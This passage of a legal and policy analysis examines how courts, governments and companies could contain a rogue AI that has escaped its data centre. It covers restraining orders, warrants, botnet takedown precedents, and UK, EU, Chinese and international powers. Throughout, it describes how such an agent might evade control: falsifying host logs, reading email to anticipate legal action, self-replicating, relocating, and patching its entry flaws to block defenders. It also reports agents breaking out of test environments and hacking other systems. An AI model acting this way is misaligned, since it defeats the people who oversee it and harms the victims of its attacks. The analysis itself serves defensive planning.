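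Somebody would therefore have to go to the site and shut down the generators or turbines. But anyone with the access and authority to do that could instead switch off only the AI's machines and leave the other tenants' running. This makes a grid disconnection much less useful. It would mainly help if officials could not enter the building safely, or if they could wait for the fuel to run out.

### Going to court

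For these reasons, Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop". They conclude that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. The fastest option would probably be a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that keeps the situation as it is until a judge can hold a fuller hearing.

The government, or a victim such as a hospital, would file a lawsuit in federal court and ask for the order at the same time. It would have to show that it was likely to win the case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favoured it, and that the order was in the public interest. Federal rules allow a judge to act without hearing the other side if sworn statements show that serious harm would occur before the other side could respond, and if the applicant's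 lawyer explains any failure to give notice. An order made without notice normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

The applicant also needs a legal claim against somebody, and a rogue AI makes that difficult. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an ongoing fraud, which seems to fit an agent that collects payments for fictitious consulting. But fraud requires intent, and the law does not treat the AI as a person, while the firm that runs it may know nothing about the scheme. A state could instead claim that the site is a public nuisance, which may not require proof that anyone meant harm. A judge facing an obvious emergency would probably look for a way to accept one of these claims, but neither has an established record against an escaped AI.

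The evidence would have to connect the harm to the machines. Useful sworn statements might come from the victims' security teams, a carrier that had traced the traffic, and an expert who could explain why cancelling accounts would not be enough. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the host firm's only logs are ones its agent has falsified to look clean. The firm could show them to the judge in good faith, and the judge would then have to decide which records to believe.

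A judge would also consider other people's interests, and would be more likely to approve switching off six racks than an entire building that also serves a hospital. The government might oppose a shutdown. When xAI faced a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of its data centres, the Justice Department intervened on the company's behalf, and the Defense Department called the site critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

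If carrying out the order required help from a utility or carrier that had done nothing wrong, the court could use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets judges issue orders necessary to make their other orders effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. The Court noted that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and that helping would not be a great burden. An electricity company is very similar to a telephone company, but disconnecting a large data centre is a much heavier burden than attaching a recording device.

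A court can issue an order within hours when the facts are simple. In March 2025 lawyers challenged deportation flights early on a Saturday, and a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to halt the deportations that evening. By then planes had already left, and they did not turn back. An order to cut off a data centre would likewise come too late if the rogue AI had already moved to another site.

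Court orders take longer to enforce when the recipient disputes them. In February 2016 a magistrate judge used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the two sides were still arguing six weeks later when the FBI found another way in and dropped the request, so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

A well-prepared government with clear evidence might get an order to stop a rogue AI and serve it within a day. If the government first had to work out which building the AI was in, that would take longer than the hearing. A private applicant might face another delay because federal rules generally require applicants other than the federal government to offer security for the losses a mistaken order would cause.

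### An agent that can leave

All of this assumes that the AI stays where it is. As Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and a power cut would probably come too late to stop them.

The legal process could prompt the AI to move. An agent with access to its host's email might learn about the lawsuit as soon as the host did, so the government would have a strong reason to ask for a secret order without notice to the host. Public filings and phone calls to several carriers could also reveal the plan.

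The order in which defenders act therefore matters. If they disconnect the network completely before anyone cuts the electricity, the AI cannot leave or attack anyone outside, and a court can take a few days to decide about the machines. Cutting the grid supply first would warn the AI and leave it able to escape, because the building's batteries and generators would keep both the AI and the network equipment running.

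## Who may enter, clean or seize a computer that belongs to someone else?

A rogue AI that left its original data centre might move to computers it had hacked or rented under a false name, without their owners knowing about it. The simplest lawful response is to ask the owners for help. A company that finds a copy on its own server can delete it, or invite someone else to, without going to court. The law becomes an obstacle when defenders cannot find the owner, the owner refuses, or there are thousands of owners to ask.

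### What private defenders may do

Among private defenders, cloud companies have the most freedom because they own the machines. Their terms of service usually let them suspend a customer immediately if the account is a security risk. Federal privacy law also lets a provider voluntarily give a customer's data to the government if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But if the AI has broken into a hospital's account, suspending the account would stop the hospital's systems too.

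The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, restricts what private defenders can do outside their own systems. It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending a program or command. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", which seems to cover deleting a rogue AI's files from a stranger's server. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison. The same limits apply to the AI's developer, because owning a model does not give the developer a right to enter the machines the model has escaped to.

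A defender might argue that breaking in was necessary to prevent something worse. The Supreme Court said in 2001 that it was an open question whether federal courts may accept a necessity defence that Congress has not written into the statute, so a cautious company would not rely on one. The law firm Buchalter (2026) points out that the private sector has never had an exception to the CFAA.

Companies may monitor and set traps on their own networks, but it is unclear how much further they may go. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* discusses beacons, which are pieces of code that report their location if stolen. John Carlin, a national security lawyer, put beacons in a "grayer area" and said that using one to cause damage would look more like traditional hacking back. A developer could probably hide a beacon among its model's files to learn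 where a copy had gone, but a beacon that also wiped the machine would be much riskier.

These limits have already held back a company that had a way to clean infected machines. PlugX is malicious software that spreads through USB drives and lets hackers steal files. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that one version used to receive instructions (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). Sekoia then worked out how to make the infected computers clean themselves. It left the decision on whether to do so to national authorities because a mass clean-up might face legal challenges, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. The US clean-up began almost a year after Sekoia took over the address.

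### Proposals to permit hacking back

Hacking back traditionally means that a victim retaliates by breaking into the attacker's systems. *Delegating Hacking Back*, a law review article, describes bills that would have allowed some of this but failed in 2017 and 2019. The bills would have protected victims who went outside their own networks to identify or disrupt an attacker, but not if they destroyed someone else's data, so a company could not have relied on them to delete a rogue AI from a stranger's machine.

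The Trump administration went further on 12 August 2026, when the president signed a memorandum ordering a programme in which vetted private companies would hack foreign criminal groups under government control. NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (Larson, 2026) said the order gave few details. Later that month, ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* noted that the companies' defence against CFAA charges was untested. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so the companies would probably argue that they were acting for such an agency.

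Congress has other proposals. *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a pilot scheme for private-sector hacking. A week later, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the commissions that once let private ships attack a country's enemies (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026). *Cyber pirates* (heise online) describes a similar House bill from 2025.

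The August programme and the letters of marque target foreign attackers, so they are poorly suited to a rogue AI on a server in Ohio. The server's owner would be an innocent American, and an AI with no human directing it is not a foreign criminal group. Companies working for the government on American machines would probably also have to respect the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures, because courts apply it to private parties acting as the government's instruments.

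Wider permission would be dangerous too. An AI that routed its attacks through a clinic's computers could trick a company into attacking the clinic.

### One warrant for many machines

Unlike companies, the government can enter, clean or seize someone else's computer, but it generally needs a warrant. To get one, it must show probable cause, which means a fair probability that the search will find evidence or tools of a crime. The warrant must also describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

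Until 2016 a federal magistrate judge could usually authorise searches only within the judge's own district. This was impractical against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that somebody controls remotely. According to Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), the Justice Department complained that a large botnet investigation could require simultaneous warrants in all 94 federal districts. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now allows one judge to authorise remote searches across the country if three conditions hold:

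- The government is investigating a violation of the part of the CFAA that deals with damage to computers.
- Someone has damaged the computers without authorisation.
- The computers are in five or more districts.

The same amendment also lets a judge authorise a remote search when someone has used technical means to hide a computer's location, which could help with an AI that does this.

Agents normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but a court can let them wait, generally for up to 30 days, if early notice would help the suspects.

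Rule 41 refers to searching, seizing and copying, but not to deleting. The Justice Department has treated deletion as part of a seizure, and magistrate judges have signed the warrants. Only the government takes part in a warrant application, so nobody argued against this reading.

### Three botnet clean-ups

Three operations against malicious software are the best evidence of how the government would clean strangers' computers. The table shows the number of days from an early public report of each threat to the start of the government's action.

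| Operation | Authority | US machines | Public report | Action | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | Civil restraining order; warrants for servers and domain names | Hundreds of thousands | 30 June 2008 | 12 April 2011 | 1,016 |
| Exchange web shells | One Rule 41 warrant | Hundreds | 2 March 2021 | 13 April 2021 | 42 |
| PlugX | Nine successive Rule 41 warrants | About 4,258 | March 2023 | 28 August 2024 | About 530 |

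**Coreflood** recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. The government's delay in acting could be counted as longer than 1,016 days. That figure starts with the first of the 2008 reports listed in *The Coreflood Report* (Stewart, 2008), but a version of the program had existed since at least 2002.

Infected computers regularly contacted control servers for instructions. The Department of Justice seized five of these servers and 29 domain names, and a federal court in Connecticut allowed it to run substitute servers that sent the malware a command to stop. The department's lawsuit alleged fraud and illegal interception of communications.

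The safeguards were strict. The substitute servers sent the stop command only to computers in the United States, officials did not look at stored files, and owners could opt out. The command did not remove the software, which tried to run again whenever the computer restarted. Officials uninstalled it only if the owner agreed in writing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that the owners of 19,000 computers agreed. Even so, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", according to Krebs on Security (2011).

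The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) estimates that the botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States within ten days, and by more than 75% abroad, where no computer received the stop command. This suggests that much of the success came from seizing the control servers, which kept the software from updating itself and let antivirus companies catch up.

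**The Exchange operation** removed web shells, small programs that let intruders control a server remotely. Microsoft revealed on 2 March 2021 that hackers were using previously unknown flaws to install them on its Exchange email servers. The FBI helped publish a warning eight days later, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells at the end of the month.

According to the warrant application released with the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI had the web shells' passwords, so it could log in to each one, copy it as evidence, and tell the server to delete it. The warrant listed the exact location of every web shell and prohibited agents from copying anything else. The FBI first tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert to check that it would do no harm. It delayed notifying the owners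 so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the web shells.

The FBI also did not patch the original flaws. The Department of Justice warned owners in *Justice Department announces court-authorized effort to disrupt exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* that they might still need to patch their software and expel the hackers. This restraint respects the owners, but a rogue AI could get back in through the same flaw.

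**The PlugX operation** used the address that Sekoia had taken over. French police had access to the server there, and this version of PlugX had a built-in command that made the malware delete itself. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains that the FBI could not list the infected computers in advance. The warrant therefore covered any American computer with this version of PlugX that contacted the server. The FBI tested the command, promised not to collect the contents of files, and notified owners through their internet providers.

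Agents had to wait for each computer to contact the server, and warrants lasted only 14 days, so they kept renewing them. The last one expired on 3 January 2025, 128 days after the first. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that 4,258 computers and networks were cleaned. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses, so these figures don't show what share of infections the FBI missed.

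The day counts are a poor measure of how fast the law can work, because officials had little reason to hurry over software that had been around for years. They acted much sooner against the web shells, which many hackers were exploiting at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia built a system in only a week that let countries order their own clean-ups, and describes the work as technically straightforward but legally complex.

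### How a narrow order cut off millions

Companies can also ask a court for help, and Microsoft has done so repeatedly. In June 2014 it acted against two families of malicious software whose operators used No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing. According to Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, the company applied to a federal court in Nevada on 19 June without notifying No-IP. A week later the court gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains.

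Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through, but its system failed, apparently because it could not handle the volume. EFF calculated that Microsoft had cut off nearly five million innocent names to block about 18,000 malicious ones, or roughly 280 for every target. No-IP said 1.8 million customers were affected. The last of them got their service back after nearly a week, according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014).

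Microsoft admitted the technical error and agreed that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. EFF argued that if No-IP had known about the case, it could have told the judge how many innocent customers it had and helped to avoid the failure. Microsoft had good reason to hide the plan from the botnets' operators, but that didn't require hiding it from No-IP. Defenders who want a secret order against a rogue AI should still try to consult the infrastructure's owner, through a channel the AI cannot read.

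EFF also doubted whether the order could bind the registries that had to transfer the domains, because they were not parties to the lawsuit. Google later took a more careful approach in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (S.D.N.Y. 2025), a case against a botnet of more than ten million devices, by also invoking the All Writs Act, which can apply to nonparties.

### Where a rogue AI differs from a botnet

All three government operations worked because the malicious software accepted commands from whoever controlled the right server or had the right password. Even in 2011 this was partly luck. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who was sending its commands.

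Defenders can sometimes take over a botnet even if it has no central server. Computers in the Kelihos botnet passed instructions to one another, so the FBI gave them false routing information until they communicated only with an FBI server. But a copy of a rogue AI could notice this and change how it communicated with other copies. It could also repair the flaw it had used to enter a computer, so that defenders couldn't use the same flaw. They would then need the owner's help or a new way into each kind of machine.

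Removing most of the copies is also less useful against a rogue AI than against a botnet. Cutting a botnet by 90% is a success because the remaining machines can do only a tenth of the damage. If a rogue AI had 10,000 copies and defenders deleted 9,000, the other 1,000 could replace them all in less than four days if their number doubled daily. The FBI could wait for each PlugX machine to call in because PlugX was not copying itself to stay ahead of the cleanup, as a rogue AI might.

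An operation against a rogue AI would also have to drop the opt-out. Hardly anyone wanted to keep Coreflood, but some computer owners might want to keep a useful AI, and any who opted out could preserve a copy.

Rule 41 has gaps here too. The multi-district power requires an investigation into computer damage under the CFAA, a crime that, like fraud, depends on a person's intent. Investigators might get a first warrant because they honestly suspect a human hacker, since probable cause doesn't require certainty. Their case for another would weaken once they learned that the AI was acting alone. And if the AI had paid for its machines, it might not have damaged them. Congress could close both gaps by adding loss of control over an AI to the rule's grounds for a warrant.

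A rogue AI would be easier to deal with than PlugX in one respect, because defenders could telephone many of the owners of the computers it ran on. PlugX could run unnoticed on an old home computer, but most of the advanced chips that a large AI model needs belong to cloud companies and other large organisations. A sudden jump in computing use would also give these owners a reason to investigate. This advantage would shrink if smaller models became dangerous too.

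### Acting without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment allows officials to act without a warrant in exigent circumstances, when waiting would endanger lives or let someone destroy evidence. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building, although investigators generally need one to return after the fire is out. By analogy, agents could enter a server to stop an AI that was disabling a hospital's ventilators, but would need a warrant to search the server for evidence the next week.

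The emergency exception applies only when there is no time to get a warrant. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a drunk-driving case, the Court said that police must get a warrant if they can do so without significantly undermining the search. Magistrate judges can approve warrants by telephone, as one did for the agents in the PlugX case, so officials would need to explain why even a phone call would take too long. An AI that copied itself every few minutes might be reason enough. Courts have mostly applied the exception to particular homes, vehicles and people, so cleaning thousands of computers without a warrant would be a new use of it.

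When officials search unlawfully, the usual penalty is that courts exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. That may not deter officials much if their aim is to delete an AI, because there may be no trial. Owners could sue for damages, but federal officers have strong protections against such suits. The Fourth Amendment might therefore do little to stop reckless officials, though it might slow careful ones in an emergency.

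### Who pays for the damage?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Deleting a rogue copy of an AI from someone's servers would rarely cause the owner a loss worth claiming. Destroying the servers would cause such a loss, but the government might still owe nothing if it had to destroy them to prevent a disaster.

In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose facilities in Manila the US Army had demolished as Japanese forces approached. The Court compared this to destroying a house to stop a fire from spreading. In 2023, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to the case of a Texas woman whose house the police had badly damaged while pursuing an armed fugitive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but two justices described the question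 as important and unresolved.

An emergency does not automatically excuse the government from liability. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the owners of a forest sued after the Forest Service deliberately burned their trees to contain a wildfire. An appeals court let the case continue because the government had not yet shown that the danger was imminent and the burning necessary. An official who destroyed servers after a false alarm might also have trouble showing imminent danger and necessity.

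The government is more likely to have to pay for property it uses than for property it destroys. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), it had to compensate a company whose mine it had taken over to avert a strike. If officials seized a data centre's chips to run a defensive AI, they would probably owe the owner for their use. If they destroyed the same chips to stop a rogue AI, they might owe nothing. This gives a government a financial reason to prefer the more destructive measure. Promising to compensate innocent owners in either case would remove that incentive.

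### The right to compute

Some states have begun to limit what officials may do to computers. The first such law, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar measures.

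Stopping an AI that was attacking hospitals would surely be a compelling interest, and a hacked copy is not a lawful use of anybody's computer. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. If a governor ordered a whole data centre to shut down, its innocent tenants could argue that switching off six racks would have been enough. Officials would need evidence of where the copies were, and they might not have it if the AI hid well. The law would be less of an obstacle to an official who could delete one copy and leave everything else running.

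Montana's law would mainly constrain governors and local officials, whose emergency powers over a data centre are already uncertain. It does not bind cloud companies that suspend their own customers, and it cannot override a federal warrant.

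## What powers do other governments have, and what stops action across borders?

An American warrant has no force over a server in London or Shanghai. If copies of a rogue AI were running there, American defenders would depend on what local authorities were able and willing to do. Britain, the European Union and China have all made some preparations for AI emergencies, but their powers cover quite different things.

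### What British ministers can already do

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary laws in an emergency, a broader power than the American statutes offer. An emergency includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, for example by killing people or disrupting health services, communications, or supplies of energy, money or food. An AI attacking hospitals would qualify whatever its motives, because this part of the definition depends on the damage, not on who causes it.

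The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation, so ministers could use them to order a utility to disconnect a data centre or to send officials in to switch it off. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The longest prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, which might not deter a determined operator.

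Even during the Covid pandemic, ministers asked Parliament for new legislation rather than use these powers. The powers are therefore as untested as the American powers over networks, but their wording fits a rogue AI much better.

Under section 132 of the UK's Communications Act 2003, a minister who reasonably believes it necessary for public safety or national security can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service. The direction can be limited to particular services, and the company gets a chance to object afterwards. Ofcom could therefore order each carrier serving a data centre to stop, without anyone declaring an emergency. The comparable US power over cables requires a proclamation about war.

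Section 132 applies to communications providers, so it would not clearly cover the servers. But a minister who knew which British building the AI was in would probably have the legal power to isolate it.

### The kill switch that Britain rejected

In 2026 several British politicians proposed a kill switch, meaning a legal power to order a shutdown. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted one as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services (Sobel, 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives, a Welsh nationalist and an independent.

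The amendment would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of relevant computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the company could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

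The practical duties would arguably have mattered more than the new authority. Data centres would have had to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the minister, and hold regular exercises. Control-room staff who had practised with the minister's office would have less reason to suspect that a real order was a trick.

The drafting has a serious gap, however. The last-resort power applies only to an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed", which Sobel defines as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An agent that escaped from a laboratory before release and hid on rented servers would not be available to anybody, so on a literal reading the power would cover a popular chatbot but not the escaped agent.

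The Commons finished with the Bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Sobel planned a separate bill that would go much further and effectively stop the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a British campaign group, supported that bill.

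On 11 September, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*. The government reasoned that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than the Cabinet Office seems to be, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligences built in America.

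This is a good objection to a switch that only cuts off British users, but a poor one to shutting down a British data centre, which was half of what the amendment proposed. If a rogue AI were attacking from a building in Slough, other copies abroad would be no reason to leave that one running. The government would have done better to argue that it may not need the power. Besides the two existing Acts, the Bill as introduced would let ministers give national security directions to regulated organisations, including large data centres, and these directions might be broad enough to cover a shutdown.

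Britain depends on foreign AI, which limits what any domestic kill switch can do. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports an argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Those firms had already learned from the US order of June 2026 that another government could take away a model they were using. Britain has no equivalent power over a model running in Virginia.

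Ministers had not ruled out all restrictions. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that blocking access achieves little. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was also considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control, for instance by having companies report near misses.

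The government proposed its own amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and penalise those that refused. If a British energy company used an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith fears that developers would respond by releasing models later in Britain, where by one estimate 7% of releases are already delayed or withheld compared with the United States. Such delays would harm defenders, who also want the best models. The powers Smith describes might help officials notice a dangerous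 system, but they fall well short of the power to stop one.

### The European Union's market powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

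The AI Act, the law behind these powers, sets no fixed length for this process. The Commission must normally give providers at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, but it can skip this if the matter is too urgent. In theory, it could order a withdrawal within a day, but the Act encourages discussion first, and the Commission would usually want an evaluation to justify such a drastic step.

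The speed of the response depends largely on when the Commission learns of an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If a rogue AI doubled its copies daily, each original copy would become 32 within five days.

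Some thresholds are also hard to apply quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, proposes eight criteria, tries them out on real incidents, and compares the AI Act's rules with them. It concludes that rules requiring confirmed harm will often be triggered too late when someone steals a model's weights, because the developer who notices the theft cannot see what happens to the weights afterwards. One of the AI Act's tests is whether an incident has infringed EU laws protecting fundamental rights, a legal question that an engineer cannot settle during an emergency.

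Whether the Act covers a model still in the laboratory is disputed, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

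The Act's text largely supports the lawyers if nobody outside the company has used the model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an agent that breaks out of a test was not supposed to be in the real world. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the agents ran on a model already on sale, because a provider's duty to manage serious risks continues after release. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, about five months earlier.

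Even a quick decision would affect only the provider and the market. If an escaped copy were running on a stolen server in Frankfurt, no provider would be offering it to customers, so there would be nothing to withdraw from the market. It would be up to the German authorities to isolate that server under German law, since emergency powers over networks, electricity and policing remain mostly with the EU's member states.

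### China's emergency system

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a source of national emergencies. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

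A government standards committee then published an emergency-response guide for companies that provide generative AI in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four severity levels. Companies are supposed to prepare, monitor, respond and then recover, the same four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics. The committee's separate, non-binding safety framework lists preventing loss of control as a principle.

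Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, since its rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. They recommend that regulators also require companies to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards. The response guide is also limited if an AI escapes, because it is written for the company providing the service, which may no longer control the copies.

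The state's power over networks fills much of that gap. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular areas, with the State Council's approval, to protect national security and public order in a major emergency. Lawmakers amended the law in October 2025 to mention monitoring and assessing AI risks, but it already permitted local shutdowns. Before the law existed, the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months after riots there in 2009.

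Such an order would also be easier to carry out in China than in the United States. Three state-owned companies run most of the network, so officials would not have to persuade the lawyers of a dozen private carriers. The same lack of resistance makes the power dangerous to citizens, as it was in Xinjiang, and gives officials less reason to look for a narrower measure.

### When the server is in another country

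Suppose a rogue AI is attacking Japanese hospitals from a server in Brazil. Japan's emergency laws do not apply in Brazil, and Japanese police have no right of their own to carry out a search there.

States disagree about how far this principle covers remote operations. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no such specific rule for cyber operations, and that the main limit short of force is the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. On the British view, quietly deleting a copy of a rogue AI from a Brazilian server might break no international law, but disabling a Brazilian data centre that hospitals depend on would be hard to defend on either view.

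Governments have sometimes tolerated small intrusions. In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled malicious software called Retadup and used it to make the program delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. No government seems to have formally complained. The FBI was more cautious in the Coreflood case and sent its stop command only to American machines. But tolerance of a harmless clean-up is weak evidence of how Brazil would react if an intrusion made a server there stop working.

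The safest way for a government to act in another country is with that country's consent. The main statement of the rules is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state that validly agrees to an act cannot treat it as a wrong, as long as the acting state stays within what was agreed. The permission has to come from the government, because a server's owner can give up only its own rights.

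Consent can be quick between friendly countries. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its roughly 80 members to keep a contact point available at all hours. These offices mainly preserve evidence and assist investigations, so a request to disable a data centre would have to go to more senior officials. China and Russia are not members. A rogue AI might choose to hide in a country whose government was hostile to the defenders' government, or in one where officials were unlikely to respond.

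### Two legal justifications that fit badly

If the host government refuses or does not answer, a state might call its action a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act taken to make another state stop wronging it. For example, if one government hacked another's power stations, the victim could lawfully disable the servers involved, as long as the response was proportionate and, where possible, reversible.

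This reasoning fails at the first step for a rogue AI, because no state has committed the wrong. A private company's AI does not act for the government of the country where the company is based, or for Brazil just because it is running on a server there. Working out that no government was behind the attack may also take time, as the players in RAND's exercise found.

One way round this comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If Japan told Brazil about the server and Brazil did nothing when it could have acted, Brazil would arguably be in breach, and Japan could take countermeasures. But Brazil would need time to check the claim, and some governments doubt that this duty binds states in cyberspace. Japan would also have to start again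 with each country the AI moved to. Finally, countermeasures are meant to put temporary pressure on a government, and deleting the AI would be permanent.

The plea of necessity seems more promising because it does not require a wrongdoer. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. Nobody protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity.

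A server in São Paulo is not a wreck in international waters, though. The plea has strict conditions because the state on the receiving end has done nothing wrong:

- No lawful alternative may be available, even a slower or more expensive one. If a call to Brazil's government might have worked, the plea fails.
- The danger must be real and imminent. A sincere fear that an AI might be planning an attack is not enough.
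- The action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. This would probably allow deleting one copy and rule out shutting down a cloud region.
- The state must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

The last condition could be awkward for the United States, which produces many of the most capable models. Other governments might argue that it had contributed to the situation by letting companies build the system without adequate safeguards. That argument would probably fail if a private laboratory had made a mistake, but a government whose own military had lost control of an AI could hardly rely on necessity to justify disabling computers in other countries.

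A state that meets all the conditions may still owe compensation for the damage. That seems a fair rule, and offering to pay from the start would make consent easier to get.

### Japan's authorisation in advance

Japan has decided in advance what its own law allows in an emergency. Its parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025, which takes effect in stages up to 2027. The law allows the police to enter and neutralise a server being used for a serious cyberattack, even if the server is abroad. The armed forces can take part against especially sophisticated and organised attacks.

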